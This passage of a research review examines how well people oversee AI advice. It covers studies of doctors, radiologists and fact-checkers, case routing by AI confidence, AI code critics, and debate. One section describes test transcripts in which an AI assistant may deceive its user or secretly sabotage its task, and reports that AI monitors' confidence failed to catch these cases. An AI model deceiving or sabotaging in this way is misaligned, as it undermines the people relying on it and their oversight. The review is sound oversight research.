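A randomised trial with doctors found no advantage in answering before consulting the AI, although the AI's advice was mostly good. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who could use the AI from the start scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who started with the AI scored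 about 9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

Doctors took an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 seconds when the AI came first. This difference could also be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant.

The model alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, so doctors lost little by following it closely. The main results also don't separate good advice from bad, and judging first should matter most when the advice is bad. Still, after seeing the AI's opinion, the doctors who answered first improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

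In the study by Everett and colleagues, the doctors who answered first then pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. An AI that has seen the reviewer's answer may agree with it for that reason, and the reviewer could mistake the agreement for independent confirmation. A safer system would save the reviewer's answer first and withhold it from the AI until the AI had given its own.

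### Keeping a record and drawing a box

Hospitals must also decide whether to save the AI's result in the patient's file. A small experiment suggests that doing so could make doctors more reluctant to disagree with the AI.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists read without AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw invented results that they believed came from real AI systems. The researchers had labeled four of the patients with cancer as normal and eight healthy patients as abnormal. The analysis leaves out one radiologist who had partly guessed the study's purpose.

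| What radiologists saw | Missed the cancers that the AI called normal | Recommended a scan for healthy patients that the AI called abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result, to be saved in the file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result, to be deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result, to be saved, with a box around any suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists ordered significantly more needless scans when they believed the AI's result would stay in the file than when they believed it would not. They also missed more cancers, though that difference could be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues think that doctors see agreeing with the AI as safer if a lawyer might later read what it said. An audit firm that records every warning its auditors dismiss could create the same pressure to agree. The firm could reduce that pressure by also checking cases where auditors accepted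 the AI's judgement.

A box around suspicious areas lowered misses from 33.0% to 20.7%. With five radiologists and four cancers, the difference is only two or three readings out of 20. The radiologists always saw the boxes in the last session, when they were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time, so familiarity could explain some of the improvement.

None of the four cancers had a box, because the AI had called those images normal. The researchers suggest that boxes on other images saved radiologists effort, which left them more attention for the images without one. This is possible, but it conflicts with the mammography experiments in which radiologists did worse when nothing was marked. Even with boxes on other images, radiologists missed far more of these four cancers than they did without AI. Boxes clearly helped them find more of the cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

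### Warning people about errors

Warnings are easy to add, and companies already put them on many AI products. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments. The participants, who had no medical training, judged whether invented tissue samples contained more dark cells or more light ones. An AI gave correct advice on 50 of the 60 samples and wrong advice on the other ten, which all had the same close ratio of dark to light cells.

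In the first experiment, 175 students read one of two sentences about the AI's accuracy, or nothing about it, before they began. On samples where the AI's advice was wrong, students told that 20% of its recommendations were wrong made errors 13% of the time. Students told that 80% of its recommendations were correct made errors 20% of the time, and those told nothing about its accuracy did so 29% of the time. The two sentences give the same information, so the wording may matter, but the difference between 13% and 20% could be chance.

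The second and third experiments warned people that AI can be biased and make mistakes. In the second, the warning reduced errors on samples with wrong advice from about 30% to 17%. In the third, the error rate on those samples was 32% with almost the same instructions and 35% without the warning. A group without AI made errors on only 4%. A general warning is therefore unreliable, and even in the experiment where it helped more, it left much of the harm in place.

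The warning did seem to help after the AI was gone. When people in the third experiment went on to classify samples alone, those who had read the warning repeated the AI's mistake on 15% of the relevant samples, compared with 24% for those who had not. People who had never used the AI made errors on 6%.

Warnings did no visible harm in these experiments, but the task was so easy that people hardly needed the AI. On a harder task, a warning could make them reject good advice as well as bad. Ignorance of the error rate was not the main problem either, since people can't use an overall rate to work out which recommendation to doubt. Students who had read nothing about the error rate estimated afterwards that 22% of the advice was wrong, close to the true 17%, but they had followed the wrong advice more often than the other groups.

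Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments support this. All the raters who had AI help read warnings beside it, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still followed its mistakes.

Stronger warnings have not clearly worked with experts. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) had 92 radiologists rate both breasts on 15 mammograms. Their ratings were correct 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Before they began, some watched a video in which authorities in medical AI described its pitfalls, and others watched one about its strengths or about both. The groups did not differ significantly in errors or time per case. However, each of the seven groups had only about 13 radiologists, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

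The radiologists had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, much like one of the forcing steps in the meal experiment, and they clicked it on 84% of the mammograms. Such a button gives people a chance to think for themselves first but doesn't ensure that they do.

### Explanations that people can check

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also gave some radiologists explanations. One group could open a coloured map of the areas that supposedly led to the AI's suggestion. Another could also see how much features such as the shape of a lump and the patient's age had contributed. Neither group made significantly fewer errors than radiologists who saw only the suggestion, and the time they took didn't differ significantly either. Radiologists opened the map in 83% of the cases where they had one, but looked at the list of features for more than two seconds in only 9%. The study is therefore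 weak evidence of what such a list could do for someone who read it.

Explanations can make an AI's errors harder to catch. *Who Does What?* cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate how often a language model was right. A model can write fluent reasons for wrong answers as well as right ones, and those reasons can make a wrong answer look more careful.

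Whether an explanation helps people catch an AI's errors may depend on how much work it takes to check the AI's answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* treats reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the expected benefit. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. Suppose an AI adds up 200 invoices and gets the total wrong. A paragraph about its method won't help an auditor find the mistake, because the auditor would still have to add up the invoices. A list of monthly subtotals might help, because the auditor can compare them with the company's monthly records and recheck only the month that doesn't match.

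*AI Watchdog* also describes research in which an AI broke a data analysis into smaller goals and stated its assumptions. Users could edit both. This design made it easier for them to verify and correct the results. In another study, people who saw part of the AI's solution accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but people who saw the complete solution did better still.

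The complete solution helped in that study, but the full output did harm in the fact-checking experiments. This is possibly because each step of a worked solution can be easy to verify, whereas checking a summary of several web pages for omissions requires reading the pages.

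## Is it better to divide cases between people and AI than to have them work together?

A reviewer who works with an AI has to decide how much to trust it on each case, however the AI presents its help. Routing removes that decision by giving each case to whichever of the two is more likely to be right. For example, an AI might be right on 95% of the cases where it is confident and 55% of the others, while people are right on 75% of both groups. If each group contains half of the cases, the AI and the people both score 75% overall. If the AI decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the rest, the score rises to 85%.

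When cases are divided, people could still see the AI's opinion on the ones they receive. A perfect reasoner would never do worse with that information, so hiding it improves accuracy only if people use it badly. Routing cases by confidence raised accuracy in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments, and the Swedish screening trial used AI scores to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Neither study settles whether people would do better without seeing AI predictions.

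### Chest X-rays with and without predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied this question with 227 professional radiologists, who judged chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated the chance that each patient had various abnormalities and said whether to follow them up. They saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with an AI's predicted probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

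The AI saw only the X-rays, but it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their estimates came no closer to the experts' answers. Seeing the clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer, though the experts had seen the history too, which may explain some of that gain. A statistical formula that combined the AI's predictions with the estimates of radiologists who had seen the history did better than the AI alone, so those estimates contained useful information that the AI's predictions lacked.

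AI assistance had no effect on average because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. They also became less accurate with the AI's predictions in cases where they would have been confident on their own that nothing was wrong.

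### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model to the radiologists' estimates and found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions only about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence would deserve, while giving their own view almost full weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own view, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

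An invented example shows what the second error does. A disease affects 10% of patients, so the odds of having it are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies those odds by nine, raising the chance of disease to 50%. The AI detects the same shadow and also reports 50%. Its report adds no new evidence, so the estimate should stay at 50%. A radiologist who treats the report as independent evidence multiplies the odds by nine again and arrives at 90%.

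If the AI instead reports 30%, it has rated the same shadow as less alarming than the radiologist did, so the radiologist should probably lower their estimate of 50%. But 30% is three times the usual rate of the disease, so a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence would raise their own to 79%. Giving the AI a quarter of its proper weight (on a logarithmic scale) would still raise it to 58%.

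The real radiologists made this mistake. When the AI put the chance of an abnormality between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although the model implied they should have lowered them.

The two errors partly offset each other. In the example where the AI also reports 50%, a radiologist who makes both errors ends up at 63%, and one who only double counts ends up at 90%. Training radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make them less accurate unless they also learn to discount the evidence that they and the AI have both seen.

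These radiologists trusted the AI too little, which is compatible with the finding that wrong AI advice has misled many others. Someone who is 60% sure of an answer should usually switch when an AI that is right 90% of the time disagrees, and will then be wrong whenever the AI is. Reviewers can therefore lose accuracy on the AI's errors and still, on average, give its advice less weight than its accuracy warrants.

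Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best way to assign cases of airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, assuming a radiologist's reading costs $10. If a missed diagnosis does less than $100 of damage, the AI should decide almost every case. If the damage is large enough, radiologists should decide about half of the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction.

Nobody has tried this division on the radiologists, who might read differently if they knew they were getting only the cases the AI found hard. The AI was also an academic system from 2019 that gave only a probability and marked nothing on the image. The results are good evidence that radiologists are bad at combining such probabilities with their own judgment, but they don't show that quoted evidence or a well-placed mark would be equally unhelpful.

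### A routing rule for fact-checkers

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a routing rule on people. In the first stage, 1,501 people recruited online each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, earned more for correct answers, and saw the right answer after each statement. They also saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities so that about 80% of the statements given an 80% chance were true.

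This let the researchers compare people with the AI at every level of confidence. When the AI gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, anyone who followed it would have been right 90% of the time. People did worse because they overruled confident predictions too often. When the AI gave 50%, following it was no better than tossing a coin, but people were right 62% of the time. People did better than the AI only when its probability was between 33% and 69%. The best rule was therefore to let the AI decide everything outside that range and send the rest to people, along with its prediction.

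In the second stage, about 2,000 new participants tried this rule and several alternatives.

| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's prediction | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's prediction | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its prediction | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its prediction | 74.9% |

Dividing cases between people and the AI beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points. Showing people the AI's prediction on the cases they received added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. A small gain makes sense because the AI already decides the cases where its prediction is informative, so people get those where it isn't very informative. If people must make every decision, perhaps because a law requires it, the predictions are worth showing, since they raised accuracy by about 3.5 points.

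The fact-checkers' main error was overconfidence in their own judgement. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to weigh the AI's advice properly would have added only 0.1. They suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may misjudge their own abilities but trust outside advice. This is only a guess, because the two experiments differed in many other ways.

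People add less when the AI is better. The researchers used the first-stage results to predict how routing would work with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with access to the web. Sol alone was right on 86.4% of the statements. The best routing rule would send 13.9% of them to people but raise accuracy by only about 0.4 points. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's prediction, accuracy would drop to 83.0%. For these predictions, the researchers assumed that people respond to a given probability in the same way whichever model it comes from. They also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and attributed 12 to incorrect or ambiguous labels in the answer key.

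### When confidence does not reveal the errors

The Wikipedia statements suited routing well because the AI's confidence was informative and people could look things up when it was unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used a much wider mix of 1,886 items. Some were expert science questions, some required looking up facts or reading long documents, and others were transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user or secretly sabotaging its task. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and 420 people recruited online answered without AI help.

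On the 952 items in the final test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the most common human answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone, or about four items. The results by task type show that three of these were factual look-ups and one was a science question. Routing corrected none of the AI's mistakes about deception.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. Perfect routing would have sent all of these items to people and raised accuracy to almost 78%, which is still fairly low. The routing rule actually used achieved less than a twentieth of that possible gain.

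Part of the problem was that, on the transcripts about deception, the AI was no more likely to be highly confident when it was right than when it was wrong. On the transcripts about sabotage, it was wrong about 40% of the time and still highly confident. Its confidence was much more useful on a mixed set of 191 items, where a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 80% of the time.

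But knowing when the AI is unsure doesn't help if people do even worse on those items. In Xu and colleagues' study, the AI was right on 37.7% of the 122 test items on which it had been least confident for that type of task, while individual people were right on 28.4%. Routing worked in DeepMind's experiments because unaided raters beat the AI on the sentences it was unsure about.

The researchers then showed other participants the AI's two most likely answers to these items, each with a short explanation. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own score. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the 5.3-point rise could be due to chance. People also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct. When the researchers took the most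 common answer from each group, the improvement shrank to about 3 points. The routing rule's best score on the full test stayed at 69.3% when it used these assisted answers.

They also tried dividing up the work within each item. The AI split each item into an average of about nine smaller questions, answered them, passed the ones it was unsure about to a person, and assembled a final answer. This helped with factual look-ups and long documents. However, on the 17 deception transcripts in the low-confidence set, it got every final answer wrong, whereas the most common unaided human answer had been right on nine. The AI's smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation. For a chat about gardening, it asked about gardening and never asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

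Xu and colleagues tested one small model and no domain experts, and their experiment was far too small to reliably detect a gain of 0.4 points. Participants could also consult other AI tools, which may have made their mistakes more like the model's. Experts might well have answered more of the science questions correctly.

The deception results are still troubling. Human and AI errors differed most on this task, so people had the most to contribute, but confidence was no help in choosing which items to send them. In one set, people noticed attempts to manipulate the user while the AI noticed technical threats.

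### The wider record

Most research on people working with AI does not test dividing cases between them, but it does measure the loss from combining their judgements informally. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. Only 171 of the comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations. The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a shortfall of 0.23.

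This supports the premise of routing, but "better of the two" here means better on a whole task. Routing requires knowing who is better on each case, and a person who is worse overall may still be better on some cases. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results in studies where people and AI handled different parts of the work, but they call this finding exploratory because those studies may have differed in other ways. The gardening example shows that a poor division can lose the question altogether. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction for the new analysis, and the researchers made only small checks.

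People might combine their judgements with an AI's more successfully if they could learn from feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. With this feedback, people and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone, and without it slightly worse. The evidence for a difference is tentative, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally.

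The Wikipedia fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement and still overruled the AI too often. Thirty statements may be too few to learn from, but many reviewers get far less feedback than that. A radiologist may not hear about a missed cancer until years later, and a lawyer may never hear about a missed document.

### What routing needs

Routing cases by the AI's confidence requires that confidence to be calibrated and to be lower on the cases the AI gets wrong. The AI in the study by Xu and colleagues was right on about 77% of the deception transcripts. If it had reported 77% confidence on every one, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not have helped anyone choose which transcripts to send to people. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating confidence, and none worked on deception.

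People must also be right on enough of the cases where the AI is wrong. An organisation can measure this by having people judge a random set of cases without seeing the AI's answers, then counting how often they are right at each level of AI confidence. If they do no better than the AI on the cases where it is least confident, sending those cases to them adds cost and may reduce accuracy. The organisation would then need different reviewers, or reviewers with information the AI lacks, such as the clinical histories that helped the radiologists.

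Whoever does the measuring needs cases with known answers and has to repeat the measurement whenever the model or the mix of cases changes. They also have to include the cases the AI decides alone, because most of the remaining errors may be there. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the predicted routing rule gets 13.3% of statements wrong. People would be right on roughly 62% to 69% of the statements they received, so about 60% to 70% of all errors would be on statements no person had reviewed.

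Someone therefore has to keep checking a random sample of the automated cases. If the AI is expected to be wrong on 2% of them, a sample of 300 should contain about six errors, and finding 15 would be a clear warning that the error rate is higher than expected. The checker should judge each case before seeing the AI's answer, and mixing in some known failures would help keep the checker alert. Finding rare failures takes much larger samples. If one automated case in 1,000 contains a grave error, even a checker who never misses one would have to read about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of finding one.

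## Do AI critics and debaters help human judges find flaws?

Two schemes use AI to help people find flaws. In one, a critic model lists possible flaws in an output, such as a piece of code, and a person decides which criticisms are sound. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind count such critics as a form of "rater assistance". In the other, debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks a winner.

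AI critique relies on people being able to check a complaint more easily than they can find a fault. A programmer may miss a line that fails when a list is empty, but can confirm the failure in a minute once someone points to it. AI critique also relies on people to reject invented faults and keep looking for ones the critic left out. The mammography experiments give reason to doubt that they will keep looking.

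Debate leaves the judge with less searching to do, because each debater has a motive to find flaws in the other's case. Debate depends on lies being easier to expose than to defend. The judge must still follow the argument, wait for the reply and be willing to give up a mistaken belief.

### Critics for summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an early test at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list every flaw they could find in short summaries of longer texts. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques from a model and could adopt any of them with a click. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the flaw they planted. People with critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without. The writers accepted 71% of the flaws listed by people with critiques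 and 73% of those listed by people without, so the extra flaws were not mostly invalid.

Across all the summaries, people with critiques listed about 50% more flaws than unaided people. They took most of these from the model, about as many as unaided people found in total. This implies that they contributed only about half as many flaws of their own. The drop is consistent with people searching less but doesn't prove it, because the model had probably already listed some of the flaws they would have contributed.

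Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tried critique on computer code. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, largely on ChatGPT's code after contractors had added subtle bugs to it. In one example, a function was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only that the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that another folder whose name began the same way would pass the check. It also exaggerated the seriousness of other points in the same code.

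The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but they caught about a quarter of the inserted bugs, while CriticGPT caught roughly three quarters. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors caught fewer mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because of gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

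Some contractors instead started with a review written by CriticGPT and could delete, edit or add comments. The researchers compared these human-AI teams with people working alone and CriticGPT working alone, using bugs that a contractor had caught earlier in ordinary work.

| Who wrote the review | Real problems caught | Invented bugs and trivial complaints | How often raters preferred it to an unaided person's review |
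|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Fewest | Fewest | – |
| CriticGPT alone | More | Most | 62.8% |
| Person with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT | In between | 60.4% |

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) emphasises that people with CriticGPT outperformed people without it 60% of the time. But CriticGPT did about as well on its own, and the difference between the two results could easily be due to chance.

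The people in the team improved the reviews by removing false complaints, which is useful because, as OpenAI acknowledges, its trainers sometimes label answers wrongly after seeing an invented bug. But if a team catches only as many bugs as the critic alone, the result doesn't show how well the person searched. Suppose a person alone finds 30 of 100 bugs, the critic finds 75, and the two together find 75. The person may have stopped searching and accepted everything the critic found, or may have searched well but judged badly, finding ten more bugs and deleting ten correct complaints. If the team had caught fewer bugs than the critic, the person would have discarded more correct finds than they added, as the reviewers in the legal simulation did. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors often deleted comments and less often added any.

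The critic can catch more bugs by making more complaints, but it then also reports more bugs that don't exist. The researchers had the model write 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose one by its predicted quality plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus gave a more complete review with more false claims. The researchers did not know which bonus size would produce the best training data.

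Finding more real bugs is useful only if it leads people to better verdicts. In one experiment, critiques did not significantly help contractors decide within 20 minutes which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct. The critic could not spot the bugs in the wrong solutions. In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported one, people who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. However, the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, and nobody checked whether people were right to agree.

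### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The first debate experiments with human judges found no benefit. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that giving readers one argument for each of two answers did not make them more accurate. The same group then added a round of replies, written by professional writers, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges had up to five minutes with the story for each judgement. They were right about 75% of the time without the arguments and 72% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Judges saw quotations from the story in both conditions, and quotations had raised accuracy in the earlier study, so the evidence suggests that quotations helped but adding arguments to them did not. Raters in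 Google DeepMind's fact-checking study likewise gained nothing from two opposed arguments.

Later researchers hid the story from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters, mostly students from a university debate team, could read the story and show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater and adviser.

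| Who argued | Judge with no help | Judge with one adviser | Judge with two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | – | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | – | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

In the study by Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Debate therefore seems to help more when a lone adviser would be good at deceiving people.

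When judges can't see the story, almost any help looks valuable. Judges with no help were close to guessing, so the rise from 60% to 88% includes the benefit of seeing any of the story. Comparing debate with a single adviser is fairer. Judges of human debates did better than judges with a single human adviser, even though they saw less of the story on average (3.5% versus 5.8%). The advantage apparently came from having an opponent present, not from seeing more text.

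Expert overseers can often read the material themselves. An engineer reviewing AI-written code, for example, could spend the same time reading the code instead of judging a debate about it. The experiments in which judges could read the story are closer to this situation, and in those the arguments did not help. The experiments with hidden text better represent someone who must approve a conclusion drawn from 10,000 files. But judges in those experiments had an unusual advantage, because software can verify that a quotation is genuine but usually can't verify a claim that a bridge design is safe. People who could read the stories without a time limit answered 89% of such questions correctly, so at best debate made judges about as accurate as people who read the text.

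Judges of debates could also be careless. Michael and colleagues examined the roughly 24 debates in which the judge chose wrongly. In 38% of them, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

### Debate with newer models

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about Covid-19 judged claims about the disease. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, argued from reference sources, either as a lone adviser or as both sides of a debate. The paper separates the sessions where the adviser argued for the truth from those where it didn't, so judges' accuracy can be calculated for each.

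| Help | Right beforehand | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser arguing for the truth | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser arguing for a falsehood | 61% | 37% |
| Debate | 63% | 70% |

Judges' accuracy fell by 24 points when their only adviser was wrong, much as doctors' accuracy fell when they followed flawed diagnostic advice. Debate modestly improved accuracy without making judges depend on a single adviser who could mislead them.

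The overall advantage of debate depends on how often the adviser is wrong. In this study, it argued for a falsehood about half the time, and judges were right on 60% of claims overall. If judges responded the same way to an adviser that was right on more than about 70% of claims, they would be more accurate on average with the adviser than with a debate, but they would still accept most of the adviser's errors. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the user of a deployed system usually sees a single model's answer, like the judges with one adviser.

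*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent human evidence. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated statements about little-known technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters' only advantage over the judges was greater knowledge; they had no text that the judges couldn't see. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading three short turns from each side. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

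This result is weaker than it looks because guessing would give 50%, so a group that started at 41.3% would be expected to improve by almost nine points just by answering at random. The percentages imply about 92 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is clearly better than guessing or than the 48.8% of judges with an adviser. Better support comes from people who read the same kind of debate before discussing it in small groups. Their accuracy rose from 52.0%, close to chance, to 63.0% before any discussion, although the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Together, these results make it likely that debate between current models helps people somewhat on unfamiliar subjects, though the judges still chose the false statement about 40% of the time.

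One possible reason is that people who know little about a subject are easy to persuade of either side. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models were equally persuasive when arguing for truths and for falsehoods if the person started with low confidence. Falsehoods were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. The experiment had no second model to rebut the first, so it doesn't refute the case for debate, but it suggests that any benefit from debate would have to come mostly from the rebuttal.

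Some studies, including *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), replace the human judge with a weaker AI. These experiments matter for automated training, but they can't show whether a person would become complacent. AI judges also don't reliably respond as people do. When Carro and colleagues used AI judges, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

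### Critics in everyday use

AI critics have come into everyday use much faster than debate has. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that checks every proposed code change at OpenAI. By October 2025, it was also checking more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. Unlike CriticGPT, it can read the whole codebase and run the code. Programmers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

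OpenAI deliberately made this reviewer comment less often than it could, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. The reviewer should comment only when the expected saving from a correct warning exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected harm from a false one. Suppose an uncaught bug wastes 60 minutes, a comment takes 10 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 60% chance of being right saves 18 minutes on average (36 − 10 − 8). One with a 20% chance loses 14 minutes (12 − 10 − 16), so the reviewer should withhold it.

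If the reviewer withholds five such comments, one real bug goes unmentioned on average. When there is no comment, the programmer can't tell whether the reviewer withheld a suspicion or found no problem. The reviewer comments on 36% of changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and leaves the rest unmarked. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee. They also report that fewer accepted changes now need later bug fixes. This is encouraging, but they give no figures, and much else about programming changed over the same period.

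AI critics also check the tests that developers use to measure AI models. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 to be broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before they could see the AI's analysis. They judged 249 to be broken, so they were not merely repeating what the agents found. However, the audit had no comparison group that saw the analysis from the start.

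AI critics also seem useful but incomplete in scientific reviewing. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey about AI-written reviews that AAAI-26, a large AI conference, provided alongside human ones. Respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine measures of quality, but thought them more likely to exaggerate minor issues. Of those surveyed, 49.4% agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. The survey measured opinions rather than counting errors.

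A critique that several people share may also make them miss the same things. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers, who worked without that critique, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is only a hint, but the effect would matter because panels exist partly so that one member can notice what the others overlooked.

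### Flaws that the critic misses

None of these studies of critics reports how many of the flaws that the critic missed were found by people. In the study of summaries, the rise from 27% to 45% is compatible with very different rates for those flaws. Suppose people accepted 90% of the planted flaws that the model pointed out. If the model pointed out 28% of all the planted flaws, people must have found about 27% of the rest, the same as the overall rate without help. If it pointed out 40%, they found only 15% of the rest. Saunders and colleagues published the planted flaws and the critiques that people saw, so other researchers could still check which case is closer to the truth.

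The CriticGPT results can't settle this either. McAleese and colleagues tested the teams on bugs that a person had already caught, and did not separate the bugs CriticGPT had named from those it had not. The gap matters more for OpenAI's newer reviewer because so many people use it. Trębacz and colleagues measured how many known problems the reviewer could find again, which leaves out any that both people and the AI have always missed. They also give no figures on how carefully programmers read code that the reviewer did not comment on. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed. If one in ten of those is faulty, the audit missed about 45.

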